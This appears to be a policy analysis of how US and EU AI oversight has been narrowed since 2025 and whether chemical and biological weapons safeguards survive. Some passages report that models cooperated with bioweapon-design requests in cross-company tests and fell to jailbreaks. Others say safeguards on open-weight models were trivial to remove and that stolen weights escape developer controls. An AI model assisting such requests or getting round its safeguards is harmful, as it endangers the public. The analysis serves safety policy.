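# Keeping safeguards against AI-enabled chemical and biological weapons when AI oversight is reduced

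## The misuse risk and the protections against it

A weapons carve-out is a set of binding safeguards against chemical and biological weapons misuse that stays in force when a government removes or blocks its other AI rules. It would apply mainly to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Laws often define these models by the computing power used to train them. Many laws and company policies group chemical and biological weapons with radiological and nuclear ones under the initials CBRN.

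The argument for singling out chemical and biological weapons is that they could cause enormous harm, while most uses of AI have nothing to do with them. But biology and chemistry are dual-use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, abilities that speed up drug discovery and diagnosis may also help someone build a weapon, so a rule meant to prevent weapons development can easily obstruct medical work. A government that wants to keep only the rules it needs therefore has to know where and by how much AI changes an attacker's chances.

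### What a weapon takes besides information

To make and use a biological weapon, someone has to plan the work, obtain materials, carry out laboratory procedures by hand, produce enough of the agent and find a way to deliver it. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the research institute RAND, describes getting information from a model as one small step in this long process. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), she describes technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout the process.

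Experts disagree about how high those barriers are. The disagreement is largely about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing and cannot fully write down. The biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, takes her main evidence from the Soviet weapons programme. Scientists at one institute designed a weapon and sent extensive instructions and samples to a second facility, but its staff could not produce the weapon until the designers came to work beside them. Reaching production took years, and much of that time was spent adapting the process to local equipment, skills and conditions. She adds that teams hold knowledge that no single member has, and that covert groups learn badly because they have to hide.

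Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think this reliance on tacit knowledge creates a false sense of security. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemical work for an explosive, and they argue that language models can put into words what such a project needs to succeed. In their dialogues, three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a demanding virology task. The dialogues did not test whether a reader could carry out that guidance, which is the point in dispute.

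A later analysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio complicates both positions. According to Homeland Security Newswire's summary, transcripts from a 2025 laboratory trial show that the models frequently gave novices wrong advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was probably not the only thing holding them back. Better models will give wrong advice less often, but it is much less clear that they can make up for a lack of practice.

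### Uplift

The standard measure of what AI adds is uplift: the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task with an AI system, compared with the same person using other available resources. Let $p_0$ be the chance of success with those other resources and $p_1$ the chance once the person also has the AI system. Uplift can then be a difference or a ratio:

$$U_{\text{difference}} = p_1 - p_0 \qquad\qquad U_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

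In an invented example, $p_0$ is 0.1% and $p_1$ is 0.5%, so the ratio is 5 and the difference is 0.4 percentage points. A newspaper could truthfully report that AI makes an attack five times as likely to succeed, and a developer could truthfully reply that 995 out of 1,000 such people would still fail. How worried to be also depends on how many people try and what one success would do. If 1,000 people tried, the expected number of successes would rise from one to five.

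The same numbers show how the stages of the pathway interact. The overall chance of success is a product,

$$P = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n$$

where each $q$ is the chance of getting through one stage, given that the person has got through the stages before it. A product of probabilities can never exceed its smallest factor. Suppose that our attacker had a 20% chance of planning the work correctly and a 0.5% chance of getting through everything after that, which gives the 0.1% we started with. An AI system that made the planning perfect would lift the total to 0.5%, and there it would stay, however good the planning advice became. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) makes this argument about real systems: the hardest stages, at present the physical ones and those that depend on tacit knowledge, cap the whole chain, so large gains in information may not meaningfully affect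 the realised risk. That is right about the difference. It is less right about the ratio, since a fivefold gain at one stage multiplies the whole by five, however hard the other stages are.

Researchers also have to decide which task to measure. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes knowledge-based uplift, where a person can describe a design or procedure better, from "real uplift risk", where the person can carry it out in the lab. The gap between the two is large, especially for people without relevant expertise, and trials so far have found clearer gains on computer-based tasks than on physical ones.

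Measured uplift also depends on the baseline. Most studies compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. Once anyone can download a capable open-weight model (one whose trained parameters people can run and alter without the developer's control), that model arguably belongs among the "other available resources". A new model's uplift over it could then be small even though the total danger had grown. Uplift thresholds can also be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company for setting its threshold at "material uplift" without defining how much is material.

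### Novices, scientists and states

Attackers start from very different values of $p_0$. A novice, meaning someone without laboratory training, starts near zero. A general-purpose model can find and explain relevant material for them faster than a web search could, and it can help when something goes wrong. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, judge that lone actors mainly gain this kind of support, and that a lack of expertise and the difficulty of physical execution still hold them back. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also stresses that a person without background knowledge cannot tell good advice from bad.

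Chan and colleagues suggest that people with even basic university training in biology may benefit more from AI models than novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can evaluate the answers. Specialists in a neighbouring field can use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists in the field itself mostly gain speed and breadth. Some scientists are also insiders with legitimate access to a laboratory, and safeguards on a model do little against someone their institution already trusts.

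State programmes already have staff, money and facilities, so AI probably gives them the smallest relative uplift. However, Chan and colleagues warn that a modest improvement can matter more in absolute terms when a state combines it with specialists, proprietary data and advanced infrastructure. There is some evidence of state interest. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed five cases from December to August in which it had disrupted activity that could have supported biological weapons development. Anthropic read the cases as evidence of significant dual-use research associated with state actors of concern, who routinely evaded its access controls, and not as a sign of imminent attack. Intent was hard to establish, as one would expect when the same experiment can help develop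 a vaccine or a weapon.

Experts still disagree about whether AI mainly makes skilled people more efficient or puts a weapon within reach of unskilled people. The answer affects policy because the two groups call for different defences. RAND (2026) argues that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone individual, whereas a well-funded group or a state is more likely to respond to higher costs or a higher chance of getting caught.

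### Chatbots, agents and design tools

This debate involves three kinds of AI system. A chatbot is a language model that answers in text. An agent is a language model with software that lets it plan a series of steps and carry them out using other programs or, in some laboratories, robotic equipment. A biological design tool is a model trained on biological data to predict or design molecules, proteins or genomes. Its output may be a genetic sequence that a layperson could not interpret.

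Safeguards for chatbots carry over badly to biological models. Developers can train a chatbot to recognise and refuse a dangerous request. Chan and colleagues note that biological models contain no representation of the user's intent and cannot refuse, so most of the protection has to come from outside the model. Their output is also far from a weapon. Researchers have used such models to generate complete genomes for working viruses that infect bacteria, but Chan and colleagues found no published study that took an AI-designed human pathogen from design to experimental validation. Predicting a structure, designing a protein and producing a viable organism are separate achievements, and a new organism is not necessarily dangerous.

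Language-model agents might lower the expertise that a user needs to work with biological tools. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* and found that they could carry out initial interactions with such tools. A more speculative worry is that an agent could start a weapons project unprompted. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that there is no public evidence of an agent having done so.

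### Chemical and biological risk

Most laws cover chemical and biological weapons together, but the two differ in the scale of harm they can cause. A chemical attack harms people in the area the chemical reaches, but a contagious pathogen replicates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contrasts such a pathogen's potential for global spread with the localised effects of conventional weapons. Natural pandemics give a sense of the possible scale. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026) cites at least 7 million reported deaths from COVID-19 and an estimated $13.8 trillion in lost global output through 2024. Guerra says on RAND's podcast (2026) that the 1918 influenza killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people. When the possible harm is this large, even a small difference between $p_1$ and $p_0$ deserves attention. This argument does not apply to biological agents that aren't contagious.

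Controls on materials also differ. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to declare listed chemicals and admit inspectors, and governments license trade in many precursors. The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable verification system, and living material multiplies, so measuring quantities is less useful to inspectors. National security experts mostly rank the biological danger higher. In a survey of more than 100 of them that Bettelheim and Owens describe, the top concern was biology capable of causing a pandemic, ahead of chemical attacks. This ranking does not justify dropping chemistry from a carve-out. Researchers have shown that a drug-discovery model can list tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours, though this did not involve making any of them. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that evaluators have given chemical risk less attention,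 so part of the apparent gap between the two risks may reflect a difference in testing.

### Where misuse can be stopped

Protections can act at six points. The first is training data, from which a developer can leave out sensitive material such as certain pathogen sequences. The second is model behaviour. Developers train general-purpose models to refuse harmful requests and often add classifiers, which are separate models that read requests or answers and flag or block dangerous ones. The third is user access. A developer can withhold some capabilities from the public while offering them to vetted scientists, an arrangement known as trusted access. Chan and colleagues consider access the most important layer because a developer who has released a model's weights can no longer monitor its use, screen its output or revoke access.

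Monitoring is used after release. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* relays RAND's argument that signals which look ambiguous to each developer or supplier can form a recognisable pattern when pooled. The fifth point for intervention is the purchase of materials. In synthesis screening, suppliers of DNA and RNA check what a customer has ordered and who the customer is. This check happens at the point where a digital design becomes a physical molecule, so it can help whichever AI system the customer used, if any. Law enforcement is the sixth point, and it has an effect even before any arrest. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley cites past weapons programmes that suspended work, moved equipment and in some cases destroyed stocks at the prospect of an inspection or a police visit. She would put more effort into this end of the pathway, and into export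 controls, before regulating a new technology.

No single layer of protection is reliable, so RAND proposes nine that reinforce one another. For a carve-out, it also matters which law each layer depends on. AI law directly affects training data, model behaviour, access and monitoring. Synthesis screening and policing can continue even if every AI statute is repealed, as long as they already have their own legal basis.

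### Four ways of reducing oversight

The simplest way to remove a safeguard is for a legislature to repeal the statute that contains it, or for a president to revoke the executive order. This can end a weapons safeguard that nobody objected to, because it was part of a broader law or order. For example, the 2023 US executive order on AI called for evaluations of whether AI could lower barriers to CBRN threats, alongside many provisions on unrelated subjects. A new president revoked the whole order in January 2025.

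Preemption occurs when federal law blocks state law on the same subject. The state's statute may remain in place, but the state can no longer enforce it. How much protection is lost depends on how Congress drafts the federal law. Congress can set a federal minimum and let states demand more, replace state duties with equivalent federal ones, or block state duties without replacing them. Only the last option leaves a gap, but a developer could not tell from the state's law alone which one Congress had chosen.

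A government can also rely on voluntary promises instead of legal duties. Such promises can help: in 2025 several major developers, acting under their own policies, released models with heightened safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make progress towards a weapon. But a company can rewrite its policy, its competitors need not have one, and no regulator can penalise a company merely for breaking its promise. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, argues that biosecurity needs more than voluntary safeguards, particularly clear triggers for action before a crisis.

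The loss of testing capacity is the hardest to see, because every rule may remain in force while officials lose the staff, funding or access to models they need to check a developer's claims. In the United States, much of this work falls to CAISSI, the Commerce Department centre that tests advanced AI models, which was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026. Universities and private firms could not easily replace such a centre. The *International AI Safety Report* explains that researchers who run or publish weapons-related studies risk violating national security law or the weapons treaties, that they often use harmless substitute tasks instead, and that governments classify much of the relevant data. The United Kingdom has been adding capacity. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, its new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the government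 and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose own models are among those the lab has to be concerned about.

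## How oversight has been narrowed and what was kept

Since January 2025 the US government has revoked a general set of AI rules, tried to override state laws and set up voluntary arrangements with developers. Officials did not set out to make an exception for weapons risks in any of these steps. Whether protections against chemical and biological misuse survived depended mostly on which document or agreement had established them.

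### The Biden order and the AI Action Plan

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. According to AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, the order applied mainly to the government. But it also required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the Commerce Department. The order defined these models partly by their potential to help non-experts make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, so weapons misuse was one of the main reasons for the requirement.

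Federal agencies did much of the practical work. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) reports that by July 2024 the AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI, had issued guidelines on how developers could prevent misuse of increasingly capable models. A later fact sheet, archived by The American Presidency Project, reports that the institute had begun testing major models before release under agreements with two developers and had asked for comments on the responsible development of AI for chemistry and biology. It also reports that the Department of Energy had tested models for risks to nuclear security.

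Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the only duty that made developers report to federal officials, as well as the instructions to agencies to evaluate CBRN risk. Officials could still test some models for weapons risk, because the testing agreements were between the institute and the companies and did not need the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names the companies as Anthropic and OpenAI. It also notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. Federal criminal law on chemical and biological weapons did not change, since it had never depended on an AI order.

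Six months later the administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* says the plan generally treats AI as a matter of national competitiveness. The plan's biosecurity section was stricter than much of the rest. It recommended requiring institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that carry out synthesis screening. It called for enforcing this rule rather than relying on suppliers and buyers to attest that they complied. It also proposed that suppliers share data on suspicious customers, and that CAISI work with national security agencies to evaluate frontier models.

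These proposals put most of the protection at the point where someone buys materials and placed no duty on model developers. The plan also aimed to expand the supply of biological data. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* lists recommendations to set minimum quality standards for the biological and chemical data that developers use in training, and to explore a programme to sequence the genomes of life on federal lands. Some of that data could also make biological models more capable of harm. The plan only recommended actions, so agencies still had to turn the screening proposal into a rule.

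### The effort to override state law

After the federal reporting duty ended, developers' remaining legal duties were mostly in state law. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* reports at least two failed attempts in Congress to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, including a proposal to make some federal funds conditional on states not enforcing them. In December 2025, Trump signed the order "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence".

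A president cannot preempt a state statute by executive order. The December order instead directed White House advisers to recommend a federal law that would preempt state laws, and directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge them in court. The Attorney General announced the task force on 9 January 2026. The order also said the recommendations should not propose preempting state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure, or the state's own procurement and use of AI. It did not name weapons safeguards among these exceptions, but it allowed officials to add other topics.

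Officials added topics in March 2026, in the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but not weapons safeguards. The framework asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", with three exceptions. States could still enforce laws of general applicability, including laws to protect children, prevent fraud and protect consumers. They could also use their zoning powers to decide where AI infrastructure goes and set rules for their own use of AI. Press accounts that described the exceptions as child safety, infrastructure and procurement were roughly right. The words "chemical", "biological" and "weapon" do not appear in the framework.

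Some state law on weapons would survive under the first exception. A state that makes it a crime to possess a toxic weapon could presumably still prosecute someone who used a chatbot to make one. A law that requires developers to test whether their models would help such a person is much less likely to survive, because the framework would bar states from regulating AI development. It would also stop states from penalising a developer for a third party's unlawful conduct with its model. Together these provisions would remove most of a state's power to act against weapons misuse before an attack, and much of its power to act against a careless developer afterwards.

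The framework recommends that Congress ensure that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand frontier models and that they plan for any concerns, in consultation with developers. It also opposes any new federal rulemaking body for AI. Congress could follow both recommendations without requiring any developer to do anything about chemical or biological risk. If Congress followed the framework to the letter, it would block the states' duties without replacing them. But the framework is only advice to Congress, so state laws stay in force unless Congress or a court blocks them.

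### Executive Order 14409

In May 2026 the federal government appeared to be paying more attention to these weapons. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that leading US companies had agreed to submit models to the Commerce Department before release. A group of agencies under CAISSI would test them for demonstrable risks involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The administration did not disclose the terms of the agreements or what it would do about a bad result. At the time the White House was considering an order that would have required government approval before deployment.

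The order Trump signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, was much milder. The White House summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents it as a measure for innovation, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. The third section of the full text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes how the testing should work.

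Several agencies first develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and the security of government systems, then decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask the government whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with the officials to choose those partners. Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the section cannot be used as authority for mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

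The order does not mention biology or chemistry. Its section on criminal enforcement directs the Attorney General to prioritise the statutes on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud, and covers other crimes only where the offender uses AI while breaking into a computer. The law firm Latham & Watkins described the order as light-touch and focused on cyber risks in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The Congressional Research Service likewise finds that the order deals mainly with cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, and warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if officials draw the criteria too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

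The order's cyber threshold may well bring many of the chatbots and agents relevant to weapons misuse to the government's attention, because the most capable general-purpose models tend to be good at both hacking and biology. But a biological design tool may have no hacking ability at all, and would then never qualify, however useful it was to an attacker. Even when a model does qualify, the order neither requires nor forbids officials to test it for biological or chemical risk. It makes their access subject to conditions on how they use the model, and a developer could presumably negotiate conditions that allow or exclude such tests.

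The choice of decision-maker also suits a cyber test better than a biological one. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the head of an intelligence agency makes the final decision on coverage, rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISSI. The order gives the institute only a consultative role, although its staff were preparing to test for all three risks in May. The order does not cancel their work, and one of its general provisions preserves agencies' existing legal authority.

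### The secret framework and open-weight models

On 4 August officials met companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia to go through the testing framework that the order required. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House did not plan to publish it and would share the details only with companies that might take part. A week later, Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) described the framework as a classified benchmark that agencies would run on models before wider release. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had access to it.

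The public has only the order, which directs the agencies to measure cyber capability. Outsiders cannot know whether the framework also includes any test for biological or chemical risk, what score makes a model "covered", what officials do when a model does badly, or how the framework relates to the Commerce Department's agreements from May. Officials may have added thorough weapons tests, or they may have left them out because another agency was supposed to be doing them. A legislator deciding whether a federal weapons safeguard is needed would have to treat these two cases very differently, but has no public evidence to show which is true.

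One leaked feature of the framework is an exemption for open-weight models. *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two sources who said that the administration announced the exemption to companies at the meeting on 4 August. Mitchell's sources in *SCOOP* (2026) said that the models were exempt for the time being and that officials were considering whether to include them. On either account, the government had no plans to test open-weight models under the framework as it stood. Testing before release would matter most for these models because their release is irreversible.

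The government had also shown in June that it could act without the framework. Forlini reports that it used export controls to effectively take two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market, then worked with the company to strengthen their security before they returned. This was far more forceful than anything in the order. But the Congressional Research Service describes the case as one of advanced cyber capability, so the case is little guide to what the government would do about a model that was dangerous only in biology.

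### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The documents mentioned biology and chemistry again in the autumn. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's main commitments. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". An internal team is to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator is to assess them, and an independent board committee is to oversee the arrangement. The signatories add that these steps may later be worth writing into law.

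The Accord names a wider range of risks than Executive Order 14409 but is just as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The Accord is also vague about what companies must achieve. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it establishes no common auditor or testing method. A company could meet all four commitments with a chemical test that another company would consider far too easy. The Accord also sets no threshold at which a developer must add safeguards or hold a model back.

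Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force to follow up on the Accord. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force is to consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. Daws's *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026) adds that its chair may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

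The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. The study covers three subjects: biosecurity and dual-use applications, cybersecurity, and the control of models. Chemical risk is not a separate subject, though "dual-use applications" could include it. The Force is also building a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (successful attempts to get round a model's safeguards). These reports could help counter weapons misuse if they include what users were trying to obtain. Officials did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

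In November, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the Justice Department formed its own task force to coordinate AI cases and folded into it the group that Attorney General Pam Bondi had announced in January. Its targets include misuse by foreign states, international criminal organisations and people engaged in fraud "or other unlawful conduct", which is broad enough to include a weapons case. The task force also coordinates the department's civil litigation on AI, so officials who might prosecute an attacker work alongside those whose lawsuits could remove a state's safeguards.

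On 3 December the Force met the signatories of the Accord again and set deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. By 31 December 2026 each company should have an internal team and an external auditor. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for its controls and aim to have its board committee review compliance. The companies also agreed to announce a plan for technical controls by the end of December.

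The White House's description of that plan is narrower than the Accord. The Russian state outlet Sputnik quotes the passage at length in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), and the parts that CNA quotes agree with it. The controls are to monitor the alignment of models in areas "including cybersecurity and biosecurity", so that models do not access technical systems in unexpected ways. The description does not mention chemical threats or the monitoring of capabilities. Its stated purpose is to stop a model from misbehaving on its own. A model that follows a user's instructions to help develop a pathogen has not accessed any system unexpectedly, so a control built only for that purpose would miss it. However, this is only one sentence of a press statement, and the Accord itself still names chemical threats. The companies' published plans should show which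 version they are following.

### How the European Union narrowed its rules

The European Union has also been loosening its AI rules, but by postponing some of them. Its AI Act of 2024 places duties on "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and separate duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the same group as frontier models. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus came into force in July 2026. It postponed the duties on high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The package also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

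The Omnibus kept the duties that have applied to developers of models with systemic risk since August 2025. These developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission published a code of practice to help companies comply, which lists CBRN risk among those they have to consider. Europe thus gave businesses more time where they had complained most about cost, but kept the part of the law that deals with weapons.

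EU legislators could fairly easily delay other parts of the Act without reopening the duties on models, because those duties have their own chapter and timetable. The Biden order had no such divisions to protect its weapons provisions. The comparison has limits, since the European duties cover systemic risks in general and are much broader than a weapons carve-out. They are also legislation, which no president or commissioner can revoke alone.

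### The case for light regulation and the replies

The administration's main argument is about competitiveness. Executive Order 14409 attributes US leadership in AI to the talent of its industry and the government's refusal to burden it with regulation. The March framework adds that fifty different sets of state rules would hold the country back, and that AI development is a matter for the federal government because it crosses state borders and affects foreign policy and national security. Trump also argues that the United States cannot let China take the lead. Mitchell's sources defended the secrecy of the testing framework by citing national security and saying the document was still changing.

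Some of these arguments are persuasive, particularly for weapons. A model that a developer tests in California is available in every other state, and state officials rarely have the security clearances or expertise to judge a weapons evaluation. A test that reveals exactly what the government is looking for could also help an attacker. But the argument about fifty sets of rules supports a single federal rule, and the March framework does not propose one for weapons. The cost argument is also weaker for a rule as narrow as a weapons carve-out.

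Critics have focused on the rules being both secret and voluntary. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy research organisation, objected in Forlini's report to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Even Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that favours rapid technological progress, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, also criticised the decision, and Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom-of-information request for the framework. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reports lawmakers' complaint that the strategy is "ad-hoc".

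Chilson's distinction is useful for biological and chemical testing, where the case for classifying the test questions is particularly strong. The government could keep every test question secret and still publish which kinds of risk it tests for, which developers take part and what happens after a failure. Publishing this information would help an attacker very little and would answer most of the questions the framework has left open.

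### After the November elections

The elections of 3 November 2026 ended Republican control of Congress. Early results gave the Democrats at least 54 of 100 Senate seats and at least 252 of 435 House seats, with two Senate and 25 House races uncalled (Novak, *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*). The new members take their seats in January 2027.

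The most immediate change is in investigation. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the new majorities will look into the AI companies' dealings with the administration. Committees with subpoena power could also demand the testing framework and question officials about it, in a closed session if necessary. They could then learn whether the framework covers biology and chemistry, even if the public does not. The majorities will also write the budgets that federal testing depends on.

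Passing a law will be much harder. Even if the Democrats had won all of those uncalled races, they would have 56 senators and 277 representatives. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Any weapons safeguard will therefore need some Republican votes and, in practice, Trump's signature. The administration also needs votes from the other party to pass preemption, which it failed to get through Congress even when Republicans held both chambers. Democrats could ask for federal weapons safeguards in return. Such a deal would suit a narrow carve-out better than a general AI law, but neither side has yet committed to one.

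## Choosing what a narrowed regime must keep

Whoever drafts a federal weapons safeguard will have to decide which duties to include. A short list is easier to pass and cheaper to comply with, but it may omit a duty the safeguard needs to work.

### The case for keeping only weapons safeguards

The worst biological attack would be far more damaging than the harms most AI laws deal with. RAND built its August 2026 biosecurity strategy around events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, which would mean about 70 million deaths based on that pandemic's confirmed toll. On RAND's podcast, Guerra said that people in public health do not find this hard to imagine, since smallpox killed an estimated 300 to 500 million people in the twentieth century alone. Someone wrongly rejected by a hiring program can sue afterwards, but a lawsuit after an epidemic would achieve very little, so there is a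 strong reason to put the effort into prevention.

Sceptics reply that such an attack is very unlikely, but the low number of past attacks is only partly reassuring. The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine every year, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. This is good evidence that biologists rarely want to kill anyone, but weaker evidence about people who do want to and lack the skill. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) notes that lone attackers, terrorists and apocalyptic groups have tried biological attacks with limited success because the work is so complex, and these are the people whom AI could help most.

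Hardly anyone defends using AI to make chemical or biological weapons. In an interview with RAND, Guerra treated opposition to it as common ground. Other AI rules have much less support. Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems, but the governor signed it with reservations and the legislature then delayed it, according to Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* People who agree about the misuse can still disagree about what developers should have to do. Guerra also said that the risk is very hard to test from end to end.

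A narrow rule should also cost less to run. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a plan for federal regulation that OpenAI published in June. The plan covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and recursive self-improvement (AI that speeds up AI development). Khan, who works at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, thinks a mandate limited to extreme risks is easier to administer in principle, but she notes that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or self-improvement. A weapons-only rule would not require those measurements, but it would still need agreed methods for CBRN tests, which Khan says do not exist either. The cost to a small company would depend on where legislators set the threshold and who paid for the tests.

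The last argument for a narrow rule is that it leaves officials less room for arbitrary decisions. *AI #167*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reports that in May 2026 the White House blocked Anthropic from giving more users access to its Mythos model. Export controls on two Anthropic models followed in June. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #4*, asked people to imagine the reaction if a President Kamala Harris had restricted xAI's Grok "for no disclosed reason". Sriram Krishnan, a departing White House adviser, said that Trump would never support a formal licensing regime. Asked by an interviewer whether a future Democratic government might use the same powers, he replied, "I don't think about future governments" (quoted in thezvi's *AI #176 Part 2*).

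A written rule about chemical and biological weapons would narrow what officials can regulate and give developers a text to cite. Officials would still have discretion, and because governments classify much of the evidence on weapons, a developer might find it harder to challenge a decision made on these grounds than one about consumer fraud. Khan also observes that a narrow definition of safety is convenient for the companies because it leaves out privacy, discrimination and fraud, which account for most of their continuing compliance costs. Anyone who thinks those harms need their own AI laws has a good reason to reject a weapons-only regime, even if it works perfectly against weapons.

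The main objection to a narrowed regime is that weapons safeguards depend on general oversight and might not work without it. To test this, suppose a legislature keeps only a duty to stop models from helping with chemical and biological weapons, and developers meet it with refusal training, classifiers and limits on access. We can then consider the loss of each supporting duty in turn.

### Without testing before release

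If nobody has to test a model before its release, nobody can be sure that its refusals work. Rules that depend on a capability threshold also stop working, because a developer that has not measured a dangerous ability has no reason to add stronger safeguards.

Developers can miss such failures in their own products. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both already publicly available, cooperated with simulated requests to plan terrorist attacks and design bioweapons "with little resistance". Anthropic's models were more prone to certain jailbreaks than OpenAI's. Both companies warned that artificial stress tests do not necessarily reflect real use, and Anthropic said its set-up might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. The models are also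 old now. But the problem came to public attention only through a competitor's test, and without outside tests the first sign might be actual misuse.

A legislature could limit this duty to testing for chemical and biological risk. The testers would still need staff, security clearances and classified computers, which are general capacities that a government can lose. The head of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, resigned in July 2026 after three months, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. A month earlier, thezvi's weekly news roundup *AI #172* said that the government had told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations. If that is right, outsiders have lost one of the easier ways to notice when testing gets worse or stops.

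### Without security for model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights (its trained parameters) and has enough computing power can run it without the developer's classifiers, account checks and monitoring. The model's refusals are trained into the weights, so the thief would get those too, but could soon remove them. Guerra's team at RAND tested open-weight models and found that removing the safeguards was cheap and "pretty trivial". One theft could therefore defeat nearly every weapons safeguard that depends on the developer.

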